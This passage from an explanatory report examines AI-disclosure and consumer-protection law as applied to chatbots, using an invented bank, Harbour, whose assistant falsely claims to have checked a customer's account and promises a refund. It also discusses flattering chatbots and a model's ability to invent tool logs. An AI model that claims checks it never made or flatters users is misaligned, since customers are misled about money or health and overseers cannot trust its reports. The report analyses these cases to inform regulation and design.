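Only the sentence about accounts and refunds directly addresses the false impression that the assistant has privileged access. It also lets the customer know to contact someone who can see the account. At St Brendan's, the invented hospital, a similar statement might have prompted the patient to mention her warfarin, but a notice that she was using an AI probably would not have.

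Statements about what an assistant can access are harder to keep accurate than "You are talking to an AI," which stays true for as long as the product uses one. "It cannot see your account" becomes false on the day Harbour connects an account lookup. If connections are optional, the same statement may be true for one customer and false for another.

### Legal duties to disclose

Legislators have concentrated on telling people that they are dealing with AI.

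| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | When the business must disclose that the user is dealing with AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applies since 2 August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
| Utah's AI consumer law | In force | When the customer clearly asks; unprompted, when a licensed professional uses AI for high-risk advice |
| Maine's chatbot law | In force | When a reasonable consumer might take the chatbot for a human |
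| California's companion-chatbot law | In force | When a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human |
| California's customer-service law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | When a reasonable person is likely to take the chatbot for a human |
| New York City's customer-service rule | Proposed on 20 October 2026 | At the start of the conversation |

None of the laws in the table requires a business to tell users what its assistant can or cannot access. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) and *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) don't describe any such requirement in the New York City proposal either. Harbour could comply with every rule in the table and still leave its customer believing that the assistant had opened her account.

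Privacy law also requires some relevant disclosures, such as the EU's requirement that companies tell people what personal data they use and why. But a privacy notice usually describes how the whole company uses data, so a customer is unlikely to learn from it whether a particular chat assistant can access her account balance.

A duty to disclose AI is easier to enforce than a duty to disclose access, which helps explain the gap. A regulator can check in a minute whether a chatbot carries a notice that it is AI, and the same notice suits every company. To check a statement about what the chatbot can access, an inspector would have to know which tools the company had connected, for which customers and on what date. The company already has this information, because its software must keep a list of the connected tools in order to run them.

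Consumer law, the subject of the next section, covers warnings that a chatbot may make mistakes and bans on implying that it holds a professional licence. Such warnings were at issue in an Italian case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

According to the law firm Reed Smith, Article 50 covers four situations: AI that interacts directly with people, AI that generates synthetic content, systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, and deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest. The duty that matters most to chatbot users, in the first paragraph, requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances.

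The Act's term "provider" includes a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, so Harbour would probably have to comply itself even though it rents the model. It might not have to do much, because if the chat window already has "AI assistant" written across the top, the bank could argue that it is obvious customers are talking to an AI.

The application dates have caused some confusion because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed other parts of it. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Ropes & Gray note that within Article 50 it extended only the deadline for marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it, though many people saw it as a blanket delay. Generative systems already on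 the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The rest of Article 50 began to apply on 2 August, and the extension has now expired.

A machine-readable mark can help someone find out that AI produced a picture or passage of text, but it doesn't show what the system had read when producing it.

The Act does require developers of high-risk systems to describe what those systems can do, but to the businesses that use them, not to those businesses' customers. The EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. An ordinary customer-service chatbot would seldom count as high-risk anyway.

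### California, Utah and Maine

An older California law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase, among other things, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). In October 2025 the state added SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, operators must give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

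Utah and Maine have AI disclosure laws that cover ordinary trade. Utah narrowed its 2024 law in 2025, so most businesses now have to disclose the use of AI only to a customer who clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law requires a clear notice if a chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Sundaram reports that state chatbot laws largely require disclosure that the chatbot is not human and address safety, particularly for children.

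California's customer-service law, AB 1609, goes further. It applies to businesses that provide goods or services to customers and have more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. These businesses may not represent a customer-service chatbot as human, and they must give notice if a reasonable person is likely to be misled, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

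The law's main addition is a requirement that customers be able to ask for a human agent during regular business hours, through a common command, menu choice or spoken request. The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) makes this deadline sound stricter than it is. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirements for contact within five minutes and for a process to handle complaints about failing to reach anyone.

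This could help the Harbour customer more than the notice would, since a human agent can normally open her account. But she has to ask for an agent, and a customer who has just been promised a refund thinks the matter is settled.

The law would not help the patient at St Brendan's, because it exempts hospitals when they communicate about patient care, appointments, billing and much else. Customers cannot sue under it either. Public prosecutors enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one.

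### New York City's proposed rule

Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration presented its proposal as the first of its kind in the country, although California had enacted a similar law three weeks earlier. The city's version is broader in some ways. Sundaram reports that it would apply to any company doing business in New York City, whatever its size or location, and to any system in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. It would therefore cover old-fashioned telephone menus.

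A business would have to disclose at the start that the customer is dealing with an automated system. If it offered no way to reach a person, the city would presume a violation unless the business showed otherwise. A single step, such as pressing 0, would have to put the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If no one was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative such as a callback or an email address. Fines would run from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for the third and any later one, and violators would also owe restitution to the people they harmed.

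Another part of the proposal is closer to the problem of access. Brinsa says it would be deceptive and unconscionable to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous information. An assistant that says "I've checked your account" when it hasn't is giving erroneous information. A single false statement might not break the rule, which seems to be aimed at persistent failure, but a bank whose assistant made up refunds every day could be breaking it.

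The proposal would also establish that relying on a technology is no defence to violating any law the city's consumer agency enforces. The agency had already taken that view in September, when it and two other city bodies said in a joint statement that a business can't escape responsibility for a deceptive representation "because it was generated by a chatbot."

To justify the rule, the city cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner. Among customers who had used a chatbot, 58 percent resolved a return or cancellation, but only 17 percent resolved a billing dispute. A return often follows a fixed procedure, while a billing dispute usually requires someone to look at the customer's records and decide. As far as Brinsa's account shows, the survey did not separate chatbots that lacked access to those records from chatbots that had access but handled the dispute badly, so it can't establish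 how much of the difference comes from missing access.

The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Samuel Levine, the commissioner responsible, said the starting date would depend on how many comments the agency received, and that companies would then have a transition period.

### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

These rules depend on people taking account of the notices they receive. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether they do in June 2026 with 2,610 people. Each participant described a real conflict, such as having excluded someone or made someone uncomfortable, and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified.

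A banner stayed above the chat throughout. Depending on the group, it showed one of the following:

- nothing;
- "This chatbot is AI, not human";
- a notice that the chatbot is AI and may agree with users even when they are wrong;
- the same notice, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Participants probably already knew they were talking to a machine, so the notice gave them no new information. The same would apply to customers of a bank whose assistant has a robot's face. The notice might still help someone who believed a person was typing, which is the situation the laws are meant to address.

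The two warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Trust in its honesty and good intentions fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one, and trust in its competence fell by 0.11 with both. Participants thought it somewhat less objective and were less inclined to use it again, but they felt just as understood and cared for as those who saw no banner.

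Ibrahim and colleagues then asked participants how right they thought they had been, and whether they planned to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. No label reliably changed either answer. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence, and that the labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

The contrast between opinion and influence is less certain than this suggests. Before collecting data, the researchers decided to treat a label as ineffective only if the results ruled out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest effect they considered of interest. The results did not rule out a benefit that large for participants' belief that they were in the right. The two warnings lowered that belief by 0.08 and 0.09, which may be chance, but a true reduction of nearly 0.2 would also fit the data. The fall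 in trust in the chatbot's competence, which counted as a real effect, was only slightly larger, at 0.11. The evidence on repairing the relationship is firmer, at least for the longer warning, where the estimated effect was almost zero and the data exclude a benefit of more than 0.09.

The warnings had small effects at best on both opinions and influence. The experiment had no group with a non-flattering chatbot and relied on earlier studies for evidence that flattery sways people, so it could not measure what share of flattery's influence a label might have removed.

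One of their explanations is that a general warning doesn't feel personal. People readily accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. Participants also can't do much with the warning, because they can't tell which of the chatbot's sympathetic remarks to ignore. By contrast, "It cannot see your account" concerns the user's own account, and a user who reads it knows which sentence in the reply must be false. Ibrahim and colleagues note that fact-checkers' warning labels have reduced belief in false content, and those labels also concern particular claims.

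This suggests that a statement about what the assistant can access would work better than a general warning, but no experiment described here has compared the two. A bank could do so by showing each customer one of Harbour's four sentences at random and recording who phones about a fee after the assistant fails to help.

### Confidence labels and source icons

Companies can also attach a notice to each answer instead of the whole product. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) tested such notices on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Four of the six researchers worked at Meta during the project. Each participant saw a screenshot of a phone with one question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure.

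Half of the design used wrong answers, such as watering the plant every day or starting labetalol at five times the usual dose. The researchers also varied what appeared with the answer:

| Indicator | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| None | The answer alone |
| Confidence label | "High" or "low" confidence in text under the answer |
| Confidence bubble | The same rating in a more prominent chat bubble |
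| Confidence percentage | 85 percent or 30 percent |
| Source label | Icons of sources under the answer |
| Sources and confident or doubtful wording | The icons, plus a phrase such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check |

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from one to five. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

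Before they learned this, trust was highest with the confidence label and the source icons, which scored 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations higher than the percentage. No other difference between the indicators was reliable, and none differed reliably from showing no indicator.

The level of confidence mattered slightly more than how the screen displayed it. Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Their average ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by about 0.15, so they could barely tell good advice from bad by reading it. A notice of low confidence did little to lower their ratings, which still averaged well above the middle of the scale.

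After participants learned whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer affected their trust. This is a weak criticism of the indicators, because a label is meant to help people who don't know the answer. Outside an experiment, people like the Harbour customer aren't told on the next screen that the assistant was wrong.

The more important limit is that participants saw high and low confidence ratings equally often with right and wrong answers. The study could therefore measure how strongly people react to a rating, but not whether a rating that was usually accurate would help them make better decisions. Participants also saw a picture of a chat and could not open the sources.

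The team's interviews with eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, are more directly relevant to access. Some thought a confidence score was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that a very confident answer had already been checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

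Eight interviews can't establish how common these beliefs are, but they do show that a disclosure can itself mislead users. If Ask Harbour displayed "85% confident" under its promise of a refund, a customer who thought like the first interviewee would be even more certain that someone had looked at her account.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI. Nearly 95 percent said they checked a chatbot's answers some of the time, and 79 percent thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health. The browsing records described earlier suggest that people check less than they report, since almost nobody clicked the links in Google's AI summaries, though some will have checked in other ways.

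### Designs that show access

A design can reveal how an assistant works without using a warning. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed users ten GPT-4 answers to the same question at once, so that they would see how much the answers varied. They found no statistically significant effect on trust or on how humanlike the model seemed, but with only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed one.

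In interviews, some participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign that the answers were right. That is reasonable for a question about who invented the lightbulb, but it could mislead in the bank fee case, because a model without an account tool might generate a promise of the refund all ten times.

A panel that lists connected data is a more direct remedy. Beside the chat box, Harbour could show "Can read: public help pages. Cannot see: your balance, your transactions, your past calls. Cannot: issue refunds, forward complaints." Chrome already lists the tabs that a user has shared with Gemini, but the "cannot" entries matter more, because a customer who sees only "public help pages" has to notice that her account is missing. The panel can't list everything the assistant can't reach, so the bank would have to find out what customers wrongly assume the assistant can reach and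 list that.

Software should fill in the panel from the actual list of connected tools. A panel written by staff or generated by the model can be wrong for the same reasons as an outdated system prompt. No experiment described here has tested such a panel. The nearest evidence comes from Mao and colleagues, whose participants noticed when an assistant displayed three functions instead of one. That suggests people take in what a panel shows, but not that they will remember the limits it lists when a confident reply contradicts them.

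Harbour might do better to show the statement only when it matters, though this too is untested. If a customer mentions her balance or a fee, the software could place the line "This assistant has not seen your account" directly above the reply. She would have less to read, and she would see it just as she was about to rely on the answer.

A visible record of tool calls would show what the assistant did in a particular conversation. Below the message promising a refund, the software could write "Searched help pages: 1 page found. Account lookup: not available. Refund: none issued." Customers could then tell Harbour's version with an account tool from the one without it, even if both gave the same reply. The software that runs the tools would have to produce the record, since a model can invent a log as easily as it can claim a check it never made.

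None of the experiments described here tested this either. The interviews give some reason for caution, because someone who takes a link as proof of research may take "Searched help pages" the same way and stop reading before "none issued". A record also can't show that the model used a result correctly. Harbour's staff could still use the record to find false promises, and a tribunal could use it to establish what a chatbot had done, which Air Canada never explained in *Moffatt*.

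An assistant could direct users to an official page when they ask about the company itself, as Anthropic and xAI have instructed their assistants to do for questions about prices. With this approach, Air Canada's chatbot would have displayed the bereavement fare policy instead of describing it. The company would then have one text to keep correct, and customers would read wording that someone at the company had approved.

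None of the studies described here tested this design, but *Moffatt* shows one way not to build it. The chatbot's wrong answer included a link to the correct page. The official text has to replace the generated answer, because a link beside a wrong answer mostly helps the few people who open it.

An official page can give the rules for refunding an overdraft fee, but a customer who wants to know whether the bank has refunded hers needs an assistant connected to her account or a person who can open it. The message telling her that the assistant has not seen her account could include the button for reaching an agent that California will require large businesses to provide from January, which would give her a reason to press it.

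## Consumer law on misleading impressions of AI

No disclosure rule described so far would require Harbour to tell customers that its assistant can't see their accounts. Consumer law might still hold the bank responsible for letting them think it can. Companies can mostly design their products as they like, but they may not mislead customers about them. In consumer law, a representation is anything a company says, shows or implies to a customer about a product, so a logo or a page layout can count as one.

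### Deception under US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a letter to Congress that still guides its work, the FTC (1983), the agency that enforces the Act, gave three elements of deception:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about the product.

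The agency does not have to find a customer who was misled by the claim, and a company can break the law without intending to deceive anyone.

The FTC judges what a company represented by the net impression, examining "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A federal appeals court explained in 1982 that if the agency could judge only the words, advertisers could deceive people with pictures and sounds instead. Over many decades the FTC has also issued guidance on deceptively formatted advertising, such as an advertisement laid out like a news article. The layout misleads readers about who is speaking, even if every sentence is true.

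A company is not liable for every misreading of its claims. The 1983 letter quotes an older decision saying that a baker is not liable if a few people believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. A note to the letter adds that misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough for liability. When a company aims a product at a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim.

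Materiality is often the easiest element to establish. The FTC presumes it for express claims, implied claims the company meant to make, and claims that significantly involve health or safety.

### The European and British rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 distinguishes misleading actions from misleading omissions. Under Article 6, a company misleads if it gives false information, or if it is likely to deceive the average consumer "in any way, including overall presentation", even when the information is correct. The deception must concern a listed matter, such as the main characteristics of the product, the extent of the company's commitments, or the company's qualifications. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. Such decisions include whether to buy, pay, or use a right under a contract,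 and a decision to do nothing also counts.

Under Article 7, a company misleads if it omits material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, counts as omitting it. Courts take into account the medium's limits on space or time, but Harbour could hardly argue that it lacked space for one line above a chat box.

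Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice bear on chatbots, although neither involved one. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels, relying on a promise that the hotels then broke. The court held that a false claim can be misleading even if the company took reasonable care. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave a subscriber the wrong date for the end of his billing period. The court held that one wrong answer to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the mistake was unintentional and even if the customer could have found the right date himself. A bank in the EU would therefore struggle to defend a false answer from its assistant by arguing that it had taken care or that the error was isolated.

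The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had brought the directive into British law. Its consumer provisions took effect in April 2025 and keep much the same tests, including the one on overall presentation. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority no longer has to go to court to enforce them. It can now decide itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

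The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, aimed at manipulative and addictive design, among other things. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it could become law. Until then, Articles 6 and 7 remain the EU's main rules on misleading design.

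### Testing the bank's assistant

The FTC could not sue Harbour itself, because Section 5 exempts banks from the agency's authority. But other federal regulators enforce bans on deception by banks, using much the same three elements. The table applies those elements and the EU's to the assistant that claimed to have checked a customer's account and promised her a refund.

| Test | Element | Ask Harbour |
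|---|---|---|
| US | A representation, omission or practice likely to mislead | "I've checked your account" was false; the bank's name and the login also implied account access |
| US | A consumer acting reasonably | Probably met, because she asked inside her own bank's app and the reply repeated the correct fee |
| US | Material | The reply concerned money, and because of it she did not phone the bank |
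| EU, Article 6 | False information or a deceptive overall presentation | Both |
| EU, Article 6 | Concerns a listed matter | What the service does, and what the bank has committed itself to |
| EU, Article 6 | Likely to change a transactional decision | She left the fee unchallenged |
| EU, Article 7 | Leaves out material information | Nothing on the screen told her that the assistant had no account lookup |

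This case is easy because the assistant's sentence was false. Suppose instead that it had replied, "We can refund a first overdraft fee on request," which is true and comes from the public help page. A customer who believes the assistant can see her account may take this to mean that this is her first such fee and that her request has gone through. A regulator would then have to show that the name, the login and the personal manner of the reply together implied that the assistant had checked her account. Both the net-impression rule and Article 6 allow that argument, but Harbour could answer that the sentence clearly described a general policy, and the result would depend on evidence about how customers read it.

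The case of St Brendan's, the invented hospital, is harder still. Its patient did not mention her warfarin because she thought the assistant had her records. The omission was highly material, but the EU test requires a transactional decision, and deciding to swallow a pill she already has at home is probably not one. The American test is broader here because it covers a consumer's conduct regarding a product as well as her choice of it. But many US hospitals are non-profits, over which the FTC has little power. The most dangerous mistake in these examples could therefore fall outside both laws, or at least beyond the reach of their best-known enforcers.

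### What regulators have pursued so far

DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company offered to draft "ironclad" demand letters, prepare small-claims complaints and challenge speeding tickets. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features.

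The FTC did not need to prove that the letters were bad, because US law requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim about performance before making it. According to the FTC's summary of the settlement, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features, and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional service. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC made the order final in early 2025.

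Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, claiming that it was more than 98 percent accurate and had been developed on material including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that developers had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing material. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. The final order imposes no payment, but it bars Workado from making claims about how well such tools work without reliable evidence and requires it to email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

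In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software used generative AI to summarise hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Such a figure affects how often doctors reading a summary go back to the chart. The attorney general's investigation concluded that the advertised rate was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

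In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek warned users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot could invent information. It closed the case in January 2026 without finding a violation, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. The authority treated where a warning appears and how clear it is as matters of consumer law. But the warning was about mistakes in general, and such warnings had weak effects at best in the experiments described earlier.

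Several US state attorneys general have since brought larger cases, suing OpenAI in 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), their deception claim is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The states' claims are allegations, and a court could agree with the states about safety without deciding what users believed ChatGPT could see.

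Regulators have mostly chosen cases in which a company made a checkable claim in its own marketing. A test is enough to disprove a figure such as 98 percent. None of these cases depended on a logo, a login page or a progress message, so how the law applies to such cues depends on general principles and older advertising cases.

### Laws on implied professional licences

California has long barred people without a licence from using titles and letters that suggest they are doctors, nurses or other health professionals. AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, lets the state's licensing boards enforce those bans against companies that develop or deploy AI. The law covers a system's "advertising or functionality", so it applies to a chatbot's replies as well as its marketing. It also forbids any term, letter or phrase that implies a licensed person is providing the advice. Each prohibited use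 is a separate violation.

Nevada, Oregon and Illinois also passed related laws in 2025. Nevada's forbids providers from programming an AI system to indicate, "explicitly or implicitly", that it can provide professional mental health care, and from presenting it as a therapist or psychiatrist. Oregon's bars any non-human entity, including an AI agent, from using the titles of licensed nurses. Illinois restricted AI therapy itself that summer, barring companies from offering it unless a licensed professional conducts it.

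Under these laws, a licensing board does not have to show that the title "AI nurse" changed anyone's mind. In a deception case, by contrast, the company could argue that the title was not material, citing the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, in which that label added almost nothing to people's ratings. The same experiment offers some reason for a strict rule, since people sceptical of medicine, who may be the least likely to check with a clinician, seemed somewhat more impressed by the title.

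A ban on titles does little to correct false impressions of what information an assistant can access. St Brendan's could meet every requirement of AB 489 while its patients still believed that the assistant had their prescriptions. The health-care laws also do not cover "Maya, your Harbour mortgage adviser", although the rules on financial advice might.

### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published on 1 July 2026, proposed to extend the law of deception from what companies claim about AI to how they shape its answers. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The statement came out almost four months after the order's deadline, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks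 Conviction*.

The argument begins with marketing. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, an analysis by a law firm, sets out the steps:

1. AI companies present their products as tools for solving problems, and so represent, openly or by implication, that the products give the best output the technology allows.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
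3. A company that deliberately steers its system towards some other, undisclosed goal defeats this expectation.
4. Doing so is likely to be deceptive whatever the motive, even if the company did it to comply with state law.

To support the second step, the FTC cites one AI developer's finding that consumers accept answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time. That shows reliance, which is not quite the same as an expectation, since someone may skip the check because the question is trivial.

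The proposal also targets state laws, mainly Colorado's law on AI discrimination. The FTC's view is that such a law pushes companies to distort outputs and is "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed and replaced the law in May, but Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the proposal treats the replacement similarly because it still makes developers liable for discriminatory outcomes. The FTC had described the original as imposing a "broad duty", but Zweifel-Keegan notes that it would have applied only where AI was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or loans.

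Suppose a developer sells a lender a credit model as the best available predictor of who will repay, but doesn't disclose that it adjusted the model to approve groups of applicants at more equal rates, which made it somewhat less accurate. This is the kind of case the agency has in mind. The lender didn't get what it thought it was buying, and the complaint would be an ordinary one about an undisclosed product feature.

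The objections come from several political directions. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with some 20 counterparts from other jurisdictions, argues that no model has a neutral output to distort, because developers shape every model through their choice of training data and later tuning. Buyers also expect a product to keep them within the law. In 2023 one company paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software had automatically rejected older job applicants, and an employer would want its hiring tool adjusted to avoid that. In their comment, the attorneys general add that the FTC never explains how preventing discrimination makes a model less accurate. This reply is good where the original data were biased, but weaker where a developer has given up some predictive power, as in the lender's case.

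The Cato Institute objects that the FTC would become an "arbiter of truth", deciding what counts as the best possible output or an ideological distortion. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the plan with the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back its powers. The FTC has a legal reason to rely on deception here. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* points out that deception, unlike unfairness, does not require the agency to weigh the harm to consumers against the benefits. This makes it even more important to establish what consumers expect.

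On preemption, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, argues that obeying a law written to protect consumers is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override it. The International Center for Law & Economics knows of no relevant state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both it and the FTC Act. The FTC's proposal supports this. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes how a company could avoid deception by repeatedly and conspicuously disclosing that its system puts certain goals ahead of what users expect. The claim of conflict therefore looks weak, since a developer could adjust its model for Colorado, tell its customers, and satisfy both governments.

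The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, which the FTC (2026) accepted until 31 July. The document is a proposal, and even a final version would only set out how the agency interprets the existing Act, which a court could interpret differently.

### Whether the model's sentence is the company's

Harbour's AI assistant generated the sentence "I've checked your account"; no one at the bank wrote it. If the sentence does not count as the bank's representation, a regulator has to base its case on the assistant's name and the login alone.

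In a passage quoted by the Massachusetts Attorney General, the FTC's proposal states that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves" raise issues under Section 5, because they come from technological limits rather than a decision to put other goals ahead of the user's. The attorneys general warn against such a broad position because developers may become able to prevent hallucinations and would then be choosing how many to allow.

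The Hamm court reached the opposite conclusion under German rules that implement the EU directive, treating a chatbot's false answer about two doctors' qualifications as the company's own. The Court of Justice's ruling on the cable company supports the same conclusion, because a wrong answer from customer service can be misleading even if the marketing department didn't write it. State officials in the US have also begun to describe outputs in consumer-law terms. A document published by the Iowa Attorney General defines "delusional output" as output that is false or likely to mislead the user, including humanlike outputs.

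It helps to distinguish an assistant's statements about the world from its statements about the company's own service. If ChatGPT gets the capital of Peru wrong, OpenAI has not made a claim about Peru in any useful sense. Its representation is about how reliable ChatGPT is. But when Ask Harbour writes that it has checked an account, it is describing the service the bank is providing at that moment, and the customer has no better source for what that service did. A human agent who said the same without looking would have misrepresented the bank's service, and it is hard to see why the customer should have less protection because the bank chose software.

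The false check came partly from Harbour's design decisions, not only from the limits of the technology. Harbour told the assistant to resolve fee questions, gave it no way to look up fees, and did not compare its replies with the record of tool calls. Even under the FTC's narrow view of hallucinations, a regulator could therefore challenge the practice of running such an assistant, or the omission of any notice about its limits, without deciding who "said" the sentence.

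The proposal's premise is that the way a company presents a product creates an implied promise. Ironically, this fits Harbour better than it fits a developer obeying Colorado law. A chat box behind a bank's login suggests that it can access the customer's account, while a general claim to be helpful implies little about how a model should balance accuracy against fairness.

### Whether small print cures a misleading design

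Harbour's lawyers might suggest a line in the terms of use stating that the assistant has no access to customer accounts. But the FTC said in 1983 that fine print and routine disclaimers may not be enough. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. It also said that a company that makes its first contact with a buyer through deception may have broken the law even if it tells the truth later. Article 7 of the EU directive similarly treats hidden or late information as omitted.

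Disclaimers can still matter. The Hangzhou court gave a developer credit for its warnings, although those warnings were not confined to small print and the user had lost nothing.

A prominent notice has a better chance, but its effect depends on the claim beside it. "This assistant answers general questions only" could clarify an ambiguous reply such as "We can refund a first overdraft fee on request." It can't do much about "I've checked your account", which contradicts it. The customer then has two statements from the same bank and may reasonably suppose that the newer, more specific one is true, perhaps because the bank has updated the assistant since writing the notice. Harbour would do better to stop the false sentence from appearing.

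The FTC's 2026 proposal sets a similar standard for disclosures about steering. Steptoe reads the proposal as suggesting that boilerplate will not be enough, but finds that it gives companies little guidance on what would be.

### Proving what users believed

A regulator doesn't need evidence of how users understand an express claim. "I've checked your account" has one obvious meaning, which the FTC can determine from the words alone. For implied claims, the 1983 letter allows the agency to rely on its own reading if the meaning is clear enough. Otherwise, the agency will look for outside evidence that reasonable consumers take the claim that way.

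The usual evidence is a survey with a control group, like the test of a bank's name suggested earlier. The control group would see Harbour's chat window outside the app, without the bank's name or a login. If 45 percent of people who saw the real window and 25 percent of the control group thought the assistant could read their transactions, the bank's presentation would account for the 20-point difference. The other 25 points may reflect a belief that every chatbot can see everything, which Harbour did not cause.

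Misleading a small share of users could well be enough for a finding of deception. In *Firestone* (1973), a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn such a finding if an advertisement had misled even 10 or 15 percent of buyers. The experiments on trust described earlier cannot show what share of users are misled about what an assistant can see, because they did not measure what people believed about this.

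European courts do not need a survey to decide how a typical consumer would react, because the directive's preamble states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test" and leaves the decision to judges. This makes cases cheaper to bring, but it lets judges rely on guesses about psychology, as the Hamm court did when it described how far consumers trust a computer's answer.

A company's own files may reveal more than either method. The FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company intended it, so a design memo proposing to make the assistant "feel connected to the account" would be valuable evidence. So would test results showing that fewer customers phoned the bank after designers moved the chat box next to the balance. Chat logs could show customers asking about "the charge from Tuesday" without giving the amount, which makes sense only if they think the assistant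 can look it up.

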